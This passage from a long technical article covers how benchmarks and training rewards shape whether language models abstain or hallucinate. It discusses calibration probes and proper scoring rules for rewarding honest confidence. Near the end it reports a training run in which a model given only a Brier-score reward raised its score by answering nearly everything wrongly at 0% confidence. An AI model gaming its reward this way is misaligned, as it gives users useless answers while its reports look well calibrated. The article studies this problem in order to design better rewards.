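|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | −57 |
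| GPT-5 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | −108 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mar 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 | −64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mar 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | −11 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | −5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Version 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Version 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 36% | 54 | 44 |

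Much of the progress is in knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 38 points more than Claude Opus 4.1 on the original test, and 31 of those points came from more correct answers. But its hallucination rate was higher, at about 73% compared with 49%, so when it lacked the right answer, it was more likely than Opus 4.1 to give a wrong one instead of abstaining.

Google's accuracy, by contrast, hardly changed between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but wrong answers fell from 40% to 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on only about 5% of the questions in version 1.1. Of its answers that were either fully right or wrong, roughly 93% were right. It would score higher than a model that abstained on every question, even with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment could not do that without the check, although the two tests use different questions. The standings don't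 show how Google achieved this or whether the benchmark influenced it.

Memorizing the published questions seems unlikely to explain the rise in scores in general. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

### How much the headline score changes

Kalai and colleagues wanted penalties in the main leaderboards as well as in separate hallucination tests, and Artificial Analysis has partly done this. Its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one widely quoted number, didn't include AA-Omniscience when Jackson and colleagues wrote their paper. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives the test 15% of the index in version 5.0.1, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for the hallucination rate.

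So the index does not use the penalised score itself, and the combination creates an odd incentive. Let A be the share of questions a model gets right and H its hallucination rate. AA-Omniscience then contributes 10A + 5(1 − H) points to the index. Replacing an abstention with an answer that has probability p of being right raises this total when:

p > 1 / (2(1 − A) + (1 − H))

The threshold depends on the model's own record. It is about 48% for a model that is right on 20% of the questions and wrong on 40%, and about 60% for one that is right on 60% and wrong on 5%. For Claude Fable 5.1 it is roughly 100%, so answering one more question would gain it almost nothing even if it were certain of the answer. This is because H divides the wrong answers by all the questions the model failed to get right, so one more right answer shrinks that group and increases the weight of the existing errors.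 A plain penalty has none of these effects, because its threshold is the same for every model.

Still, the index gives models some incentive to abstain. Cutting the hallucination rate from Claude Fable 5.1's 69% to Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% would add 2.9 points to the index. For comparison, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 led an earlier version by 3 points. But HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions that makes up 10% of the index, still counts only right answers, so a model that abstained more on every test would lose points on that one.

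A developer can lead the index without leading on abstention. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 ranked first on the index but third on AA-Omniscience, where it answered 37% of the questions incorrectly. In September, GPT-6 Astra narrowly led on AA-Omniscience but was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Developers have also begun to report scores that penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point to the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and performance report that Anthropic published with the model. The card uses a "net score" that adds 1 for each right answer and subtracts 1 for each wrong one.

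### What happens when training rewards only right answers

A leaderboard affects a model through its developer's choices, while the training reward acts on the model directly, and the two can score answers differently. A company could compete on a benchmark that penalises wrong answers and still train its models on mathematics problems with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, because a program can check such answers with little compute.

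Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this kind of training affects abstention. They used reinforcement learning to train four small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer.

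To make such questions, they had OpenAI's o3-mini model alter ordinary problems, for example by deleting a necessary number or replacing a definite set with "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked 300 samples by hand and judged about 87% of the changes to be sound.

Refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Most of the other refusal rates after training were 1% or less. The models still had the instruction to admit ignorance, but training had favoured attempting an answer every time.

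Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, largely reversed the effect in three of the models:

| Model | Unanswerable mathematics: refusals | Unanswerable general questions: refusals | GSM8K (school mathematics): accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
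| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

In each cell, the first figure is for training on ordinary problems alone and the second is for training on the mixture. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, refused only 1% of the unanswerable mathematics problems even with the mixture, and did not learn to abstain reliably until at least 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on harder tests usually fell by a few points, but it fell by 7 to 10 points for three of the models on a set of 40 competition problems.

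These results concern questions that nobody can answer because a number is missing, while the worked example of 100 questions concerned questions that the model may or may not get right. Shi and colleagues gave "I don't know" a reward of 0 on every solvable problem, the same as a wrong answer, so their mixture still encourages a model to guess when a solvable problem is too hard for it. They also didn't measure how often the models refused general questions that do have answers, so a refusal rate of 99% may partly reflect a tendency to refuse questions indiscriminately.

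The study still gives good evidence that rewarding only right answers can weaken whatever tendency to abstain a model starts with. All four models were small and learned from mathematics problems, so the size of the effect in a leading commercial model is unknown. There is no sign that more reasoning solves the problem. The Decoder reported results on BullshitBench, a set of 100 plausible but senseless questions, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in program code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 objected to about 45% of them, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends more computation on each answer, objected to about 35%. Peter Gostev, who published the results, suspects that the later stages of training make the difference.

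### Can abstention improve without reform?

Ravikumar's description of benchmark reform as "necessary, not sufficient" makes two claims, and the evidence bears on them differently.

The claim that benchmark reform is necessary is false if taken literally. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini in August 2025, before its researchers published their proposal for reform. The model abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, compared with under 3% for its predecessor. Shi and colleagues restored abstention in small models by changing a tenth of the training data. Kalai and colleagues, who proposed the reform, also say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models and that many techniques for reducing them already work.

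Measurement still matters. A developer needs some measure that separates abstentions from errors, but it can be an internal one, so the public leaderboards do not have to change first. SimpleQA has always counted the two separately, and its 2024 paper suggested a penalised score, so OpenAI could see that GPT-5-mini was better in this respect. Shi and colleagues found the loss of refusals because they had built a test for it.

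A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. As long as the main tests count only right answers, improving abstention lowers a developer's published scores. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points below o4-mini's, and the consistency check would have lowered Grok 4's score by 13 points. Companies may accept lower scores because customers dislike false answers. Reform would remove this penalty, which seems most likely to matter to a developer that is undecided or a few points behind a rival.

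### Can reform fail to improve abstention?

The evidence that reform is not sufficient is stronger, at least for existing models. Four leading models were given the scoring rule and still scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question, at penalties of both 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. On AA-Omniscience, 33 of 36 models scored 0 or below at launch, even though the prompt stated that abstaining was better than being wrong.

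Supporters of reform can reply that the SimpleQA experiment tested models developed under the old scoring. If scores affect models through developers' choices, as Kalai and colleagues argue, any benefit would appear in later models, after developers had spent months selecting techniques by the new scores. The way existing models behave when first given a new rule can't refute that prediction.

This reply is sound, but it also limits how far the experiment supports reform. The case study shows that a developer would have a reason to adopt one technique, but it leaves open whether developers would act on that reason and whether their next models would abstain well.

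The AA-Omniscience standings come closer to a test over several development cycles, and they are mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon fit the reply's prediction. GPT-5.5 does not, since it came out five months after the benchmark and still gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it didn't get right. Five months may be too short, and the penalty's share of the headline index is small even now. There is also no comparison group, and during the same year developers changed their training methods, built models that knew more and faced customers less tolerant of false answers. A cleaner experiment would give two teams the same starting model and the same set of techniques, have one team choose by accuracy and the other by penalised score, and compare the results.

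Even a favourable outcome would leave developers having to find techniques to choose from. The consistency check takes three model calls per question instead of one. Rescoring the hidden-rule answers from the SimpleQA experiment with a penalty of 3 gives Gemini 3 Pro about 34 points per 100 questions with the check and GPT-5 about 0, but Grok 4 still scores −9 and Claude Opus 4.5 −26. A developer who ran this test would learn that the check improves scores, but that two of the four models would score higher still by abstaining on every question. The developer could not tell from the scores whether those two models lack the information to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, or have it and fail to use it.

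## Do models hold the information needed to abstain well?

Training can teach a model to abstain on doubtful questions only if the model's processing already distinguishes them from other questions, or if training can make it do so. Researchers have looked for such a signal in the model's assessment of its own answer, in how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

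### Asking the model whether its answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest method. The model first answers a question. It then receives a second prompt containing the question, the model's answer labelled as a proposed answer, and the options (A) true and (B) false. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of "(A)" can serve as an estimate of p. Kadavath and colleagues call this estimate P(True).

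The tests of P(True) used Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and covered trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematical word problems and programming. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

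The method has a built-in weakness because the model judges its mistakes with the same knowledge that produced them. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort small models' answers into right and wrong more easily than large models' answers. They suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary of what it would accept as valid, or that it may be overconfident about them.

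Most of these experiments used base models. One brief test used a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between responses shape the reward. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but temperature scaling with a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three sets of questions. The training had apparently made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews later studies that also found that assistants are more overconfident than their base models. It lists preserving the base model's signal as an open problem.

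P(True) is still in use. Terven and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-14B, an open model, in October 2026. They took z, the model's raw output score for "True" minus its raw score for "False", and converted it into a probability:

estimate of p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β))

They fitted the constants α and β on 500 trivia questions with known answers. The system showed an answer only if the estimate exceeded a threshold, which they set at 0.65 and then at 0.85. On 2,000 new questions from TriviaQA, it answered 20.2% on average, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. With a positive α, the formula keeps the answers in the same order, so it improves only calibration. With a scorer trained on labelled answers, the system answered more questions and got a smaller share wrong, so P(True) does not capture everything a model can learn about its mistakes.

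### Comparing several answers

A model that has learned a fact should give the same answer each time it is asked, while a model that is guessing may give different answers because sampling is random. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They use the term "confabulations" for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily like this.

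Counting different wordings would exaggerate the variation, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Their method therefore compares meanings:

- The model answers the question ten times.
- A language model checks the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
- The program computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread: −Σ P(g) ln P(g), where P(g) is the probability of group g.

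In the simplest version, P(g) is the fraction of the ten answers that fall into group g. If all ten agree, the semantic entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is 0.33. Five groups of two give 1.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A system can abstain whenever the entropy exceeds a chosen cut-off.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. P(True) reached 0.698, and entropy computed from wordings reached 0.691. Semantic entropy's score varied little between models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, but P(True) improved with size, so its gap with semantic entropy might be smaller in today's models.

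The program that groups answers by meaning can make mistakes. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the year 1998 and sometimes the full date, 1 October 1998. The program counted these as different meanings and flagged a confabulation. Long answers also need more preparation. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers had to split the text into single claims, reconstruct a question for each claim and have the model answer those questions again.

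In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar consistency check on four leading models that takes less compute because it uses two answers instead of ten.

### Why repeated errors escape

Agreement tests detect arbitrary answers, but a model can also give the same false answer consistently. Suppose a popular myth appears in thousands of web pages and its correction in only a few. Pretraining rewards the model for giving the myth a high probability. If asked ten times, the model may repeat the myth ten times. All the answers then fall in one group and the entropy is 0, the same as for a well-known truth. Taking more samples would not help, because it would only measure the same probabilities more precisely.

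Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot detect such errors or systematic failures of reasoning. They still think confabulations made up a large part of the errors in their experiments. They base this on a comparison with a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's activations. The classifier learned from labelled mistakes, so it could in principle recognise repeated errors too, but its AUROC was only 0.687.

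The proportions may differ in newer models. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the consistency check, as did two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's. Some of these must have passed by luck, since two guesses can agree, particularly when the question has few plausible answers. Yona and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 that found models making factual errors with high internal confidence. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can remove them.

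P(True) might catch some errors that agreement tests miss, since a model can recognise a myth when asked whether it is true. But a model that has learned the myth as fact will probably still judge it true. Someone with access to the right answer then has to supply the missing information, either by correcting the fact or by showing the model which of its confident answers were wrong.

### Signs of familiarity inside the model

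P(True) and semantic entropy can be computed only after the model has generated an answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict success from the question alone. For each trivia question, the model produced 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The researchers added an extra output to the network and trained the whole model to predict the label. They call the resulting probability P(IK), for "I know".

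On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on programming and 0.606 on story completion. Training on examples of all four tasks raised the story completion score to 0.853. A model can therefore learn to recognise questions it will probably get right, but much of what it learns is specific to one kind of question.

A model might also score highly by judging how hard a question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect was small, so judging general difficulty may account for much of P(IK)'s success.

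Later research looked for signs of familiarity that nobody had trained a model to produce. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found features that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about. The features came from a base model, but changing their strength altered how often the chat version declined to answer. Assistant training had apparently repurposed an existing mechanism.

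Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default. When a question mentions someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress these default features and the model answers. An invented name, Michael Batkin, doesn't trigger this suppression, so the model says that it lacks the information. Artificially strengthening the "known answer" features made the model claim that Batkin played chess.

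The mechanism detects familiar names, and a name can be familiar even when the model doesn't have the answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave a famous paper that he had no part in writing. His name had partly activated the features for known names, which weakened the tendency to decline. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the model declined instead.

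This is good evidence that the model has a usable sign of ignorance, but it doesn't show how reliable that sign is. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that analysing a few dozen words takes hours. Some of the interventions also required feature strengths far above those that occur naturally. A developer can't work out from a few case studies how many wrong answers the mechanism would stop over thousands of ordinary questions.

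### What stated confidence tracks

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's stated confidence makes use of any such signs, with a design borrowed from experiments on animal decision-making. A model first answered a question. In a separate step, it rated its chance of being right on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" (some models also gave a number from 0 to 100). Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or abstain. The confidence prompt contained no mention of this later choice.

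Each rating could then be compared with whether the answer was right and whether the model abstained. Kumaran also recorded the probability the model had given its chosen option when it answered. The first part of the study covered Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3, all without extended reasoning, on two multiple-choice tests.

| Confidence signal | AUROC for correctness, range over models and tests | AUROC for abstention minus AUROC for correctness, median |
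|---|---|---|
| Ten-step rating | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |

The stated ratings barely separated right from wrong answers in some cases, but they predicted abstention considerably better. The option's probability predicted both about equally well. When four reasoning models were tested on four sets of questions, the ratings again predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, by a median of 0.16. For these models, though, the option's probability was no longer clearly the better predictor of correctness. The ratings did better in four of the seven combinations where both were available, perhaps because much of a reasoning model's uncertainty lies in the steps before the final answer.

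The difference between the two AUROCs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that follows Chow's rule perfectly can also show one. The model in the worked example does follow the rule. It reports 90% confidence on 50 questions and 20% on the other 50, and abstains on the second group. Its confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.85, a difference about as large as Kumaran's average.

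To address this problem, Kumaran ran a second analysis on the models without extended reasoning. It removed the part of the ten-step ratings that the option's probability could predict linearly. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran then did the reverse, removing the part of the option's probability that the ratings could predict linearly, and the remainder still predicted correctness (median AUROC 0.69). The probability therefore held information about errors that the ratings lacked.

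Kumaran interprets the part of the ratings unrelated to correctness as a readiness to commit to an answer. It could also be ordinary error in the model's estimate of its chance of being right. If the model uses that estimate for both the rating and the decision whether to abstain, the error would predict abstention but not correctness. Under either explanation, abstention depends partly on something other than the evidence for the answer.

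Activations in Gemma 4 gave a similar result. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on the activations immediately after the model's answer, before any prompt about abstaining. The classifiers predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as all three confidence signals combined. The patterns that predicted abstention were almost unrelated to those that predicted correctness. Kumaran also took a pattern associated with low stated confidence and removed what it shared with the option's probability. Adding the remaining pattern to the activations made the model abstain more often.

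So whether Gemma 4 would stand by an answer was largely determined before anyone asked, by factors only loosely related to whether the answer was correct. The model may hold more information than the 0.66 figure indicates, because these classifiers could detect only simple patterns at one position in the text. In every combination of model and test, models also abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Methods that train stated confidence directly try to strengthen this connection between abstention and correctness.

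### How much is missing, and how much is unused?

The consistency check gives the clearest measure of unused information. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the four models' scores by 3 to 12 points per 100 questions without any outside source of facts. At least that much of their gap therefore came from information that they could produce but did not use in a single answer. Getting this information took three model calls instead of one, but the extra computation matters less for training, since a developer could run the check once and teach the model to abstain where its answers disagree.

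In the studies Yona and colleagues review, AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, whatever the model or method. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing its error rate to 5% required withholding 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them. The loss became negligible only at 0.95 or more, which is well above any result they found for questions that depend on knowledge.

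Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may lack the information to abstain much better. Classifiers that detect true statements from activations often fail on new kinds of statement. In another study they cite, researchers trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but the skill did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that models represent the truth internally but researchers have yet to find good ways to read it. Semantic entropy outperforms P(True) on the same models, so a poor result from one method doesn't prove that the information is absent.

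An AUROC below 1 also overstates the share of the gap that comes from missing information, because chance errors lower AUROC but aren't part of the gap. The model that correctly reports 90% and 20% has an AUROC of 0.85 but no gap. Published AUROCs therefore can't be converted into that share, and no study has divided the gap between missing and unused information for a leading model.

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 changed most of their wrong answers when they tried again, which means that much of the information needed to withhold those answers was available. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated most of its wrong answers, and those may carry no sign of error at all. Two models, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, still scored below 0 at a penalty of 3, even with the check. Grok 4 might get above 0 with more samples or a better cut-off, but Claude Opus 4.5 would probably need some other signal, such as answers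 that someone has graded against the facts.

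## What would make a training signal for abstention principled?

A developer who has graded a model's answers still has to turn each grade into a reward, and a careless choice can favour responses that nobody wanted. A principled reward for abstention has to pass four tests:

1. The behaviour with the highest expected reward is the one the developer wants, which here means answering when p exceeds t and abstaining otherwise.
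2. A model that learns through small changes to its weights can reach that behaviour from where it starts.
3. The developer can compute the reward without knowing p, from observable outcomes such as whether an answer matches a reference.
4. The model cannot raise its reward by making its answers worse.

Plain accuracy fails the first test because any guess beats an abstention. The penalised score passes because Chow's rule is the best response to it. A grader can also compute the score from outcomes, and worse answers can't raise it. If the model makes the better choice between answering and abstaining each time, a question is worth p − (1 − p)L or 0, whichever is larger, and neither amount grows as p falls.

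The penalised score still has weaknesses. A model gains nothing by improving an answer that it will still withhold. With a penalty of 3, answers with a 30% and a 60% chance of being right both fall below the threshold, so the model abstains and scores 0 either way. A fixed penalty also teaches the model only one threshold for abstaining. Training can stall if the model starts to abstain on nearly everything, because it then produces too few answers to learn from.

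Another approach is to have the model answer every question and report a confidence c. A program then compares c with t to decide whether to show the answer. This requires a reward that is highest, on average, when the model reports its confidence honestly.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The obvious rule, which subtracts the distance between the two, encourages exaggeration. Under this rule, a report of 80% loses 0.2 if the answer is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, an honest report of 70% loses 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average, while a report of 100% loses only 0.3.

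A rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which squares the distance. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is (y − c)², and lower is better. Its expected value is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

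The last term doesn't depend on c, and (c − p)² is 0 when c equals p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the average loss. When p is 0.7, reporting 70% gives an average loss of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

The developer needs only y to compute this score. One outcome is weak evidence about p, but over many questions the average score favours reports that match how often the model is right.

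Some rules are proper without being strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a score that depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and p is 0.7, reports of 51% and 99% receive the same score. The penalised score has the same property when a program uses c to decide whether to answer.

### From abstention to the Brier score

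Averaging the penalised score over many thresholds removes these ties and produces the Brier score, plus a reward for being right.

Dividing the penalised score by 1 + L does not change any decision. A right answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong answer earns −t, so the payoff for answering is y − t. The payoff for abstaining is still 0.

Now suppose that the model doesn't know the threshold. It gives its best answer and a confidence c. A program draws t at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and shows the answer only if c exceeds t. The average payoff is:

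∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = yc − c²/2

Its expected value is pc − c²/2. The slope with respect to c is p − c, so the expected value is highest at c = p.

An example shows where the square comes from. Suppose p is 0.6 but the model reports 0.8. Whenever t falls between 0.6 and 0.8, the program shows an answer it should have withheld. The expected loss is then t − 0.6, which runs from 0 to 0.2 and averages 0.1. Such thresholds come up a fifth of the time, so the exaggeration raises the average loss by 0.02, half the square of 0.2. A report of 0.4 would raise it by the same amount, because the program would withhold an answer worth showing whenever t fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

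Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the average payoff can take another form:

yc − c²/2 = ½ [y − (y − c)²]

The reward is half the difference between correctness and the squared error. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives it for language models by this kind of averaging, on a scale twice as large. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same formula by adding a Brier score penalty to the usual reward for right answers.

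The mathematics is much older than language models. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), the idea of building scoring rules from single-threshold losses goes back to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues. In 1989 Schervish proved more generally that every sufficiently regular proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted average of such losses, apart from terms that don't depend on the report. But the link to abstention depends on how the system uses c. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) derives the Brier score by assuming that the decision-maker compares the stated probability with the threshold without first adjusting the probability.

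### Which thresholds count most

Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much to weight each threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weights for the two most common rules. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score, ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1.

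The difference matters when errors have serious consequences. Reporting a 50% chance of being correct as 54.5%, or a 95% chance as 99.5%, adds about 0.002 to the expected Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, the first exaggeration adds about 0.004 to the expected loss and the second about 0.071, more than 17 times as much. At a threshold of 0.99, the second exaggeration would also make the system show an answer that it should withhold. The penalty for a wrong answer at that threshold is 99 points, so each such answer would score 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4 points on average.

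Even dividing by 1 + L affects the weights. It is harmless at a single threshold, but in an average over thresholds it shrinks the scores at high ones. If the developer averages the original points instead, the reward becomes c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c). This is still strictly proper, but at 99% confidence a wrong answer now scores −3.6 and a right one 0.99, compared with −0.49 and 0.5 in the rescaled version.

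No theorem determines which weights are correct. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) recommends uneven weights for models of medical risk, chosen to reflect the decisions doctors face. A developer who expects users to want at least 90% certainty could likewise put more weight on high thresholds. Putting all the weight on one threshold reproduces the penalised score, including its ties.

### Whether training can reach the honest report

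A strictly proper rule guarantees that honest reporting has the best expected score. But training moves in small steps, so it also needs the expected score to rise towards the honest report. For the Brier score, counted as a reward, the slope of the expected score with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(p − c). The expected score therefore rises as c moves towards p from any other value, and more steeply the further away c is. When p is 0.2, the slope is −1.4 for a model that reports 90% and −0.2 for one that reports 30%.

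*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that strict propriety doesn't ensure a useful slope. One of its examples corresponds to a rule that gives 4c³ − 3c⁴ for a right answer and −3c⁴ for a wrong one. The expected score is still highest at c = p, but its slope is 12c²(p − c), which almost vanishes when c is small. If a model reports 5% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, the slope is about 0.017 under this rule and 1.1 under the Brier score, so training with this rule would raise the model's confidence very slowly.

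In a simulation, Che and colleagues also made the Brier reward constant for all reports below the threshold, where the system withholds its answers anyway. The simulated model started out overconfident, and training lowered its confidence on doubtful questions only until it reached the flat region. With a threshold of 0.75, the confidence settled at 0.7499. With a stronger pull towards the starting values, it settled above the threshold, and the model answered questions it should have declined. They conclude that a proper reward is not enough, because training also depends on having no flat region within reach.

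Che and colleagues' guarantee applies to a confidence value that training can adjust directly. A chatbot usually writes its confidence as text, by choosing tokens such as "90%" or "20%". Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so a model that almost never writes "20%" gets little chance to learn when it should. They accept that the slope can then vanish at the extremes. They expect little harm in practice, because language models tend to start out overconfident instead of stuck at 0%, but they call this an observation, not a theorem. In their language model experiments, they computed confidence from activations with a linear formula, so they didn't test written confidence.

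### Why the Brier score alone rewards bad answers

Forecasters developed scoring rules for events they couldn't influence, such as rain. A language model chooses the answer it is then scored on for confidence, so it can improve its score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

Suppose the reward is only the negative squared error of the model's reported confidence. If the model reports the true probability p that its answer is correct, its expected reward on each question is −p(1 − p). When p is 0.3, that is −0.21. If the model switches to a worse answer with p = 0.1 and reports 10%, its expected reward rises by 0.12 to −0.09, even though it has become less useful.

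Adding a reward for correctness changes the balance. Let the reward be ay − (y − c)², where a is the weight on correctness. An honest model can then expect ap − p(1 − p):

| Weight on correctness | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| a = 0.5 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.36 |
| a = 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
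| a = 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 1.71 |

Che and colleagues point out that with a = 0, a small loss of accuracy raises the expected reward whenever p is below one half. Larger losses can raise it for almost any p. Even an answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.09, while nonsense with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, the highest possible score.

This has happened in training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer questions about a set of passages with the Brier score as its only reward. The model's final accuracy was 0.00% on one group of test questions and 0.01% on another. Its calibration was excellent, with an average difference of 0.005 between confidence and accuracy. When the reward also included correctness, with a weight of 1, the same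 model's accuracy on the two groups was 63% and 42%.

The average over thresholds avoids the problem because it already includes correctness. At each threshold, an honest system's expected payoff is p − t or 0, whichever is larger, so lowering p never raises the average, however the thresholds are weighted. The Brier score alone is twice the averaged payoff minus y, so dropping the correctness term subtracts one point for every right answer.

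### How much weight correctness needs

Damani and colleagues prove two things about the reward with a = 1. Whatever answer the model gives, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting p, the probability that the answer is right. Among honestly reported answers, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. The expected reward for an honest report is p², which increases with p, so the model can't gain by making deliberate mistakes.

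Che and colleagues nevertheless recommend setting the weight a above 1. In their Proposition 9, the slope of the expected reward with respect to accuracy is a − 1 + 2c, where c is the model's reported confidence. With a = 1, the slope is 0 for a model that reports 0% confidence. A right answer and a wrong one both earn 0, so the reward gives the model no immediate incentive to improve its answer. With any a above 1, better accuracy raises the reward even when c is 0.

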